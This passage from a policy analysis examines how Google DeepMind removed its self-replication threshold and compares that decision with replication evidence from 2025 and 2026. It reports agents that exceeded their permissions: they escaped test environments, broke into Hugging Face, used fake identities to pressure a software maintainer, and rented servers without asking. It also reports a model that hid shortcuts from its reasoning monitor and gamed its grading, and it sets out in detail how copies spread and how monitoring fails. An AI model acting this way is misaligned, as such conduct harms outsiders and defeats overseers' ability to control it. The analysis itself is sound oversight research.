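DeepMind did not cite the research levels in its footnote as a replacement for Autonomy level 1, but a defender of the removal could argue that they are one. OpenAI made a comparable substitution in its own policy, replacing the category "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement", according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

A model that could automate all of AI research could very likely also install itself on a rented server. The research would require it to set up machines, install other models, keep long jobs running and repair whatever broke, which is most of the technical work of running a copy. The agents that METR tested in 2023 failed at replication largely because they couldn't recover from unexpected problems, and an agent with the same weakness would also fail as a researcher.

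The defender can also argue that copies without research ability wouldn't last, because they would have to compete for work with newer and cheaper models and could soon earn less than their rent. A population that could improve itself might keep up, but a model able to do that would probably have reached a research threshold already, and its developer should have been guarding it at SL 3 or SL 4. On this view, self-copying models below the research thresholds are a temporary nuisance, and the dangerous ones get stronger protection than Autonomy level 1 was likely to receive.

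The argument is weakest in assuming that the ability to automate research will arrive before the ability to replicate, or at least not much later. Automating a whole field of research is much harder than administering a few servers. Some of the systems that Pan and colleagues tested could already copy themselves in early 2025, when nobody would have said those systems could automate AI research. An important part of replication therefore arrived well before research automation, although copying is only one part and this doesn't prove that the whole ability will arrive first.

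The rest of replication uses skills that a researcher may not need. A self-supporting agent has to find customers or victims, get through identity checks, and move when a host closes its account. A model could be very good at designing experiments but bad at all of this, while another might be competent at fraud but contribute nothing to AI research. The second kind of model is especially unlikely to reach the threshold for accelerating research, because that threshold concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole. A model that made progress 1.5 times as fast would fall short of DeepMind's example figure whether or not it could support itself financially.

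Copies also might not need to do research to keep up. If a better open-weight model came out, an agent could download it and continue the same business with the new model. The new agents wouldn't be copies of the original, so they might not satisfy the old definition, but the harm to their victims would be much the same. Even a population that died out after six months could commit fraud or attack companies in that time.

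The research thresholds are also listed in the misuse table, so their safeguards are aimed at people. Stronger security would help against a model trying to take its own weights, particularly at SL 3 and above, where RAND includes insiders among the attackers. But DeepMind acknowledged in version 2.0 that security and deployment mitigations might not be enough for models that can do AI research, and left a broader approach to future work.

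The argument for relying on the research levels is therefore strong for a model close to fully automating research and weak for one that falls well short. If models learn to support themselves before they can do research, a model with that ability would reach one of version 2.0's levels only if it were also good at evading oversight or dangerous in biology or hacking.

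## Versions 3.0 and 3.1 and the Gemini safety reports

In February 2025, DeepMind used the footnote to assign most of the risk from self-copying models to the misalignment section. It has since rewritten that section twice. In version 3.0 of the framework, published on 22 September 2025, the section placed almost no obligations on the company. In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, DeepMind added a procedure to the section but moved the section to a lower tier. No threshold in either version concerns earning money, renting servers or running copies.

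### An illustrative section in version 3.0

Google DeepMind kept both Instrumental Reasoning levels in version 3.0 but called the section "illustrative only". It set conditions for accepting the risk of models that reached its other thresholds, but set none for these two levels and recommended no security for them. A footnote also left misalignment off the list of areas where severe risks were most likely to arise, because the approach was exploratory. Google DeepMind now described the monitor that would read a model's reasoning as only "one possible mitigation".

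If a model had reached Level 1 that autumn, less than eight months after the footnote, DeepMind could have released it without breaking any condition in the framework.

The post announcing version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), gives a different impression. It describes expanding the framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The expansion was in the part on AI research. Version 2.0 listed the two research thresholds under misuse, and version 3.0 gave them their own section. Flynn and colleagues explained that a model at these levels might act without direction, and that developers would probably build it into their own AI work. DeepMind now required a safety case before large-scale internal use of such a model as well as before its release. This partly addresses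 the 2024 complaint that the framework ignored models working inside the company.

The new research section also contains version 3.0's closest equivalent to the old worry about escape, a single sentence stating that security measures "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". They do, but the recommended levels, SL 3 and SL 4, apply only to models that can accelerate or automate AI research. For a model that was good at getting past access controls but mediocre at research, Google could rely on whatever security it already had. RAND's scale also fits this risk poorly, because a model already running on Google's machines is more like an insider than an outside attacker. DeepMind acknowledged that RAND had not designed the scale for the research thresholds, but called it the most useful reference available.

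Version 3.0 made two other changes that left the remaining thresholds a poorer substitute for Autonomy level 1. The threshold for accelerating research no longer gives the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. It also now covers only a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress, not one that could, so DeepMind has to get its warning from an "alert threshold" that a model reaches earlier.

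DeepMind also replaced its two cyber thresholds with one, which covers models that help with high-impact attacks and so add to severe harm. This removed the threshold for automating attacks, which was the one most closely related to how a self-copying agent might fund itself through crime.

### Tracked levels in version 3.1

In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. It set one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL repeats the definition of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word. It belongs to a new domain that combines misalignment with AI research. The AI research thresholds in that domain are still CCLs.

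| | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Research CCLs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Significant | Severe |
| Early warning tests | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold and response plan | Not required | Required |
| Assessment of the remaining risk | Yes, repeated periodically | Yes, supported by a safety case |
| Approval before release or high-risk internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended security | None; DeepMind judges what is adequate | SL 3 or SL 4, unless DeepMind judges other security adequate |
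| Acceptable because the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies | Yes | Not on this ground alone |
| Telling governments | No provision | DeepMind aims to, if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

The CCLs are more demanding than the tracked level in almost every respect. The exception is that DeepMind promises to repeat the risk assessment periodically for a model at the tracked level, but for a CCL says only that it may update the safety case as new information comes in. Repeating the assessment makes sense for misalignment, because a company may give a model new tools or wider permissions months after release. DeepMind does not specify how often it will repeat the assessment.

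Version 3.1 handles a model that might escape better than version 3.0 did, even though it ranks the capability as tracked rather than critical. Version 3.0 called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 critical but attached no conditions to it. Under version 3.1, a governance body has to accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model at the tracked level or puts it to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google has to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

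The provisions on security are weaker. DeepMind may judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If five companies all protected such models at SL 2, each could point to the other four, and none would have to show that SL 2 could stop a model from copying out its own weights. DeepMind has the same option for CCLs, but for those, outsiders can at least compare its choice with a published recommendation.

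DeepMind dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the point at which monitoring no longer suffices, and did not mention this in its list of changes. This removed few obligations, since DeepMind had planned only further research for that level. When it assesses a model at the tracked level, it can also consider whether monitoring works. But outsiders lost a public marker, since an announcement that a model had reached Level 2 would have meant that monitoring was no longer sufficient. The same finding would now be one judgement within a longer assessment.

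Version 3.1 links severe harm from misalignment only to the research thresholds. A model that could hide from its overseers, copy out its weights and pay for more copies would stay at the tracked level unless it could also accelerate or automate research, or had reached one of the misuse CCLs. That classification is right only if copies without those other abilities could do no more than significant harm, which DeepMind did not argue in version 3.1.

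The rules are looser still for a model that can replicate but is bad at hiding. DeepMind considers the risk acceptable for any model below all the TCLs and CCLs, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning depends on the list of thresholds being complete. DeepMind allows for gaps in the list, since it keeps looking for other risk domains and expects its assessments to cover general abilities such as agency and tool use. But until it adds a threshold for replication, a model's ability to sustain copies of itself gives DeepMind no formal reason to hold the model back.

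The new tier also weakens the best defence of the 2025 removal, which is that a CCL would have obliged DeepMind to write safety cases for a danger it did not believe in. A tracked capability level (TCL) requires neither a safety case nor a fixed level of security. With a TCL for autonomy, DeepMind could, with modest effort, test for replication and reassess the risk if a model succeeded. DeepMind has said it may add TCLs for other risks, but version 3.1 has none for autonomy.

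### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for all three misuse CCLs from SL 2 to "Security Level 2+". These CCLs cover CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, a domain that DeepMind added in version 3.0. Security Level 2+ builds on RAND's SL 2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. DeepMind's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider-risk teams, red teams that imitate advanced hacking groups, and round-the-clock incident response.

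Insiders and crime syndicates were also the two groups that gave the most reason to doubt the footnote's claim that SL 2 was enough for self-copying models. If autonomy had stayed in the table at SL 2, DeepMind would presumably have raised it along with the other recommendations, but the footnote's judgement had no row there to raise. A self-copying model would still get the stronger protection if it also had dangerous hacking abilities, but not if its only other notable ability was fraud.

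DeepMind raised the recommended security level for CBRN but left the accompanying reasoning unchanged, and that reasoning still supports SL 2. DeepMind may have raised the level because it now worries more about a skilled thief or an employee passing the weights on to others. If so, the worry applies equally to a model that can copy itself.

Version 3.1 appears to be the current version, since Flynn and colleagues' post notes the April 2026 update and none later. The trade press was still reporting the changes as news that autumn, when *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described the tracked levels as tiers below Google's "red lines" for CBRN and misalignment. This is accurate for CBRN, but misalignment no longer has its own red line, because the only CCLs above its tracked level measure research ability. DeepMind plans to review the framework at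 least once a year, whereas in version 3.0 it had promised to update it that often.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its safety case

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against version 2.0 and concluded that the model had reached neither Instrumental Reasoning level, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The index also records that the model stayed below the threshold for autonomy. That result comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and "autonomy" here refers to the research threshold of that name, not to self-copying.

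Google published the detailed results some time after people could use the model. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next to follow the general release of the 2.5 series. Fortune reported a critic's worry that Google might therefore stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. A version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity might be much better than the general model at the work replication requires.

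DeepMind also argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to scheme. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the safety case independently, found it unusually explicit about the structure of its argument and some of the ways the argument might fail. But they could not tell whether it had informed a decision to release the model, even after studying the framework and the model card. They recommended that reviewers look for an explicit statement of which decisions a safety case is meant to support.

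The framework did not require one, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a CCL. The document could therefore have been research that happened to use a current model, or it could have been part of Google's reason for thinking the release was safe. Its flaws affected the release only if Google relied on it. In that case, Barrett and colleagues' objections, including their doubt that severe harm requires much stealth, also apply to the decision to release the model.

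### Gemini 3 Pro

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers Google's next main model in more detail. It addresses CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and machine learning research, with misalignment as an exploratory fifth area. The model reached none of the CCLs, so Google judged it acceptable for deployment. None of the key results Google lists for the five areas comes from a replication test.

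For the research levels, Google again used RE-Bench, giving the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each task. On two tasks it scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models, but its overall score was still well below the alert threshold. Because RE-Bench tests only a narrow part of what researchers do, Google inferred from the low score that the model could not be speeding up AI progress much either. The inference is reasonable but less secure than it looks, because in version 3.0 DeepMind expected acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, and a test of one agent on separate tasks may miss this.

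Google also left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they required internet access. This has little effect on a measure of research ability, but it means the tests provide not even incidental evidence of how an agent handles identity checks, payments or a hosting company's terms. These were among the obstacles that stopped METR's agents in 2023.

Gemini 3 Pro passed only a minority of Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness, and Google concluded that it had reached neither Instrumental Reasoning level. Google expected a misaligned model to cause severe harm in three main ways, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. It did not include escaping and running copies elsewhere among them, an omission relevant to the history of the autonomy threshold.

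Nine months after the footnote, the threat models behind the misalignment section did not include replication as a separate danger. Google could plausibly reply that sabotage comes first, because a model it guards would have to tamper with code or security controls before it could escape. But if the threat model ends with the sabotage, nobody has to estimate how much harm the escaped copies could do or whether they could pay their own running costs.

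Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not stealthy enough or aware enough of its situation. The safety argument therefore depended on the model's limited abilities, since its behaviour was not entirely reassuring. Version 3.1 also allowed Google to accept a model at the tracked level because it was very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, but this would be difficult to show for a model that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro.

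The cybersecurity work may be the closest thing in the report to a replication test. Google's threat models drew on more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including computer worms, which copy themselves. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulated complete attacks with several stages. DeepMind's 2024 replication tests showed a similar pattern. Google responded to the rising cybersecurity scores by building harder tests, but it has not published a comparable successor to its replication tests.

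Google had also changed how it set its thresholds. It had previously concentrated on capability, but under version 3.0 it tried to assess the additional harm a model would be likely to cause in the real world. This affected the CBRN results. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the CBRN early warning, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the revised warning, which Google described as better calibrated to real harm. Google still kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

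Autonomy level 1 would have been hard to justify under this approach. To estimate expected harm, a company needs a scenario with victims and a rough idea of the damage, and DeepMind had given none for self-copying in 2024. But the lack of a scenario is a poor reason to assume that the expected harm is small. Google did not try to quantify the harm from automated AI research, because the scenarios were abstract and unprecedented. It kept its thresholds for automated AI research anyway, on a general judgement that models at that level would need stronger safeguards. It could have made a similar judgement about self-copying.

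### Gemini 4 Argon

In version 1.0, DeepMind planned to test its models at fixed intervals of computing power and time. Under version 3.1, it makes a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it has become more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier argument that its risk was acceptable. Versions that owe most of their abilities to the same original training run count as one model.

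Google DeepMind has to apply this rule often, since its *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between May and September 2026. The rule lets DeepMind avoid repeating expensive tests after every small change, but someone has to decide which changes matter. Without a replication threshold, even a sudden improvement in a model's ability to set up copies of itself would not call for a new assessment unless it also brought the model closer to another critical capability level.

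Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google announced it was restricting access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withholding it from the public for now. This guards against misuse far better than against the model escaping, because Google's own staff and systems may still be running it.

Two weeks later Google published the long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and a shorter post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is good evidence about one kind of behaviour in the situations Google tested, but not about whether the model could rent a server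 and keep a copy of itself running there.

Dragan and Popa also described a training mistake relevant to the main safeguard against misalignment. Google had penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

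A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a plan to copy out the weights only if the model writes the plan down. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google rated 99.98% of reasoning transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's answer. Those figures suggest the reasoning is legible, but a clear transcript can still leave out a shortcut, as the training mistake showed. If a model left out an escape plan in the same way, Google would have to detect the attempt from the model's actions, such as an unusual transfer of data, and stop it before the weights left the company's network.

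## Replication tests since 2025 set against the 2024 definition

Google has not followed up its 2024 replication scores. The later evidence comes from government testers, outside researchers and a few incidents in 2026 in which agents acted on live systems without permission. None of it shows a model doing everything that Autonomy level 1 required. Some models can start working copies of themselves, and an agent with a cloud account can rent servers, but there is no sign yet of a copy paying for the servers it runs on.

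### RepliBench and the trend since 2023

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a set of tests for the component skills of replication, in April 2025. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

That score is generous because it counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass a task more often than not (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Allowing ten attempts is fair for a step that an agent can safely repeat, such as installing software, but less fair for an identity check, because a hosting company may close the account after the first failure.

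*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that models in RepliBench could start machines at cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and did not replicate from start to finish.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model in early 2023 to more than 60% for two unnamed frontier models by summer 2025. The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power. They struggled more with starting copies on machines and keeping access to those machines.

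This need not conflict with the trouble over identity checks, because an average over many tasks can hide one step at which most attempts fail. In a real sequence, failing that step would prevent everything after it. AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

None of the posts AISI listed on its blog between January and October 2026 announces newer replication scores, though AISI may still be running the tests without publishing the results. Today's models would probably score well above 60%, since AISI reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. AISI also found that agents do better when testers let them use more computing power, so the 2025 scores may have understated what models could do even then.

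### Acquiring resources

The high scores for obtaining money come from simulations, where an agent does not have to persuade a real person to hire it or commit a fraud that the bank fails to reverse. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that could pay for their own operation, describes today's agents as dependent on computing power provided by a human operator. It also reports that people have started using agents for trading and freelance work. If one of these agents made a profit, that would be the best evidence yet that agents can earn money, but it would not show whether the agent could have found the work and opened the accounts by itself.

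In July 2026, AISI staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and some of the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. An agent also left behind accounts with instructions, which later agents found and used.

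These agents were much better than METR's 2023 agents at getting accounts and using them under false names. But an account on a site for programmers is easier to get than a bank account, and AISI describes no attempt by the agents to earn money or start copies of themselves. AISI also could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### Renting hardware

Agents can already rent servers if someone else pays. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to scan a hobbyist network. In May 2026 it rented five large Amazon servers without asking anyone and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. Cross estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the hobbyists for donations.

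This is a single story from a trade site, but it is consistent with the RepliBench results on starting cloud machines. The servers were ordinary machines without AI chips, but at the October 2026 price the original bill would have paid for eight H100s for about 12 days. An agent with an unguarded account could therefore start a copy of a large model and keep it running for a while. The agent would not have met the 2024 definition, because the operator had supplied the account and the money. Renting servers seems easy for an agent once it has a way to pay and a host that accepts it as a customer.

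### Starting copies

Copying is the best-tested part of the definition. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models had copied themselves on machines the models already had access to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in a larger 2025 test by Pan and colleagues, one open model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts.

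These results address only the word "run" in the definition. The agents started with the weights, the hardware and permission to use it, so the experiments could not test whether a model can acquire resources, rent a server or sustain a copy there. They did show that models had advanced enough to handle the software installation at which earlier agents had failed.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale, because Pan and colleagues' test and RepliBench produced opposite results. But both results can be right, since a model may be able to copy itself onto a machine it has been given and still be unable to obtain one. Uuk and colleagues make a stronger point when they observe that neither study shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

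*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Shanghai AI Laboratory with an added obstacle. The researchers ran each agent as a service on a cluster of machines and told it to keep the service available, without mentioning copying. An automatic process kept shutting down the service's instances (its running copies). It also shut down any instances added to the same service, so the agent had to set up a separate service that the process would not shut down.

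Of the 21 model variants, 18 started a new instance in at least some runs, but only seven set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of its runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen-2.5-72B started new instances in 80% of its runs but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the service that was being cut. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 20% of its runs but exceeded three instances in 80%.

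This comes a little closer to "sustain" than the Fudan experiments did, because something was removing the copies. The removal process was very weak, though, and the researchers supplied the cluster. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models can only have copied the agent's program, because their developers do not release the weights. The results are also old, since the newest models in the replication test date from May 2025. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 only for other dangers.

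The most demanding copying test was Palisade Research's in May 2026, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agent had to break into a second machine, move a model's weights and its own program there, and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which needed only one A100 (an older Nvidia chip), succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19%.

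Closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%.

In the longest test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it.

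The researchers had made the task easy in some respects. They provided machines with suitable chips, gave each machine a simple security flaw and added no other defences. Few poorly protected servers on the internet are likely to have an expensive AI chip. On a strict reading, none of this counts towards Autonomy level 1, because the agent rented nothing. That is more a problem with the definition than with the experiment, because a copy on a stolen machine needs neither an income nor an account with a host, and so avoids the two steps for which the evidence is weakest.

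### Sustaining copies

A population of copies running on stolen machines can sustain itself only if each copy produces at least one successor before an owner notices and somebody removes it. In Palisade's tests of Qwen3.5-122B, copies made by earlier copies succeeded in replicating in 6% to 9% of runs. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to replace itself, even against targets this easy. Palisade did not measure how long a copy would last if someone were looking for it.

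The closest thing to such a measurement comes from an accident. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that models in one of its hacking tests had escaped a supposedly "highly isolated" environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

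Huxiu's *人类历史上第一次大规模AI失控始末* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that they set up self-restarting processes on 11 Hugging Face machines. These processes died out when OpenAI's test runs ended. The article retells a journalist's summary of two official reports, so its details call for caution.

If they are right, agents kept something running on another company's machines for a time, without help and against that company's wishes. But the processes apparently depended on models still running at OpenAI, which would explain why they stopped when the tests did. The processes were more like remote-controlled programs than copies of the model, and OpenAI was paying for the computing power they relied on.

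Huxiu also reports that agents based on a stronger model later gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's computing cluster. An agent with those rights would not need to rent hardware.

### The cost of a large population

In 2024, METR named the larger danger "rogue replication" and treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Ten thousand copies of an agent running on eight H100s each would need 80,000 chips. Renting them at the October 2026 price would cost about $5.3 million a day, or $1.9 billion a year. If each copy were a small model that fitted on one chip, the rent would still be about $240 million a year. The copies would have to earn more than their rent for their number to keep growing.

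The best answer to the worry is that rogue copies couldn't earn the money they need. Anyone who wants legitimate work from a model can buy it from an ordinary supplier, which pays less for chips and doesn't have to hide, so a rogue copy would have to match the supplier's price despite higher costs. The copies would have to rely mainly on crime, and each would make less as thousands of them targeted the same victims. Banks and hosting companies would also learn to recognise them.

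This is a good argument against a population that rents a noticeable share of the world's chips, but it is less convincing against a small one. Three hundred copies of a one-chip model would need only about $20,000 a day in rent, and copies on stolen machines would need none. The argument also isn't based on measurements, since nobody has tested how much an unaided agent can earn per chip.

### The definition part by part

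| Part of Autonomy level 1 | Best current evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires resources without help | High scores on simplified tasks of obtaining money and computing power in 2025 (AISI) | A steady income from real customers or victims |
| Rents hardware | An agent rented five servers on its operator's account (Cross) | Passing a real host's identity checks and paying with its own money |
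| Runs additional copies of itself | An open model copied itself through a chain of three machines (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*) | Doing so on rented machines; a closed frontier model copying its own weights |
| Sustains the copies | Self-restarting processes on 11 machines, though apparently not copies of the model (Huxiu) | Copies that cover their costs for weeks while people try to remove them |
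| Expands its effective capacity | Working copies, each able to make another (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*) | Whether the copies together earn more than they cost |

### Whether the removal looks better founded

For Google's closed models, the evidence supports the removal in one respect. Nearly two years later, no model is known to have met the full definition, so the removal has not yet hidden any known crossing of the threshold. Other companies have made similar changes. Anthropic removed replication from the thresholds for its stricter safeguards in 2026, and OpenAI's policy no longer makes releases depend on it, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

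A model that can reliably install copies of itself, and rent servers when someone else pays, might well have passed version 1.0's early warning tests by now. DeepMind would then have had to write a response plan. Removing the level ended that requirement while the capability was rising fast.

The 2026 incidents support the footnote's claim that most of the risk belongs under misalignment. The agents at OpenAI and AISI attacked outsiders while pursuing tasks their testers had set, not on a criminal's instructions. AISI's case also fits the gap in the misalignment section, because the agent was active for up to three days but hid poorly enough that ordinary security monitoring found it. A model that behaved the same way and could pay for servers could do harm without being especially stealthy.

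The footnote's misuse argument looks weaker than it did in 2025. It seemed to depend on users of Google's service having no access to the weights, and so nothing to copy. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most successful at spreading copies even though it had no access to its own weights, because it could install an open model instead. It refused in only four of 40 runs, compared with 46 of 82 for GPT-5.4. A criminal could use a closed model in the same way to start spreading copies of an open one. The old definition would not have covered this, since the copies would not be of the model itself, but it makes the claim that no heightened deployment mitigations are needed harder to accept. Uuk and colleagues count replication among the abilities that matter for both misuse and loss of control.

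Removing the autonomy level is hardest to defend for models whose weights anyone can download. In 2024 Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, completed none of DeepMind's ten challenges. Two years later a Qwen model of the same size broke into a prepared machine and copied itself there in a third of its runs. The tests are too different to compare directly, and Qwen is not Google's model. But Google also publishes open models, and its framework does not currently require it to check whether the next Gemma can replicate itself in this way.
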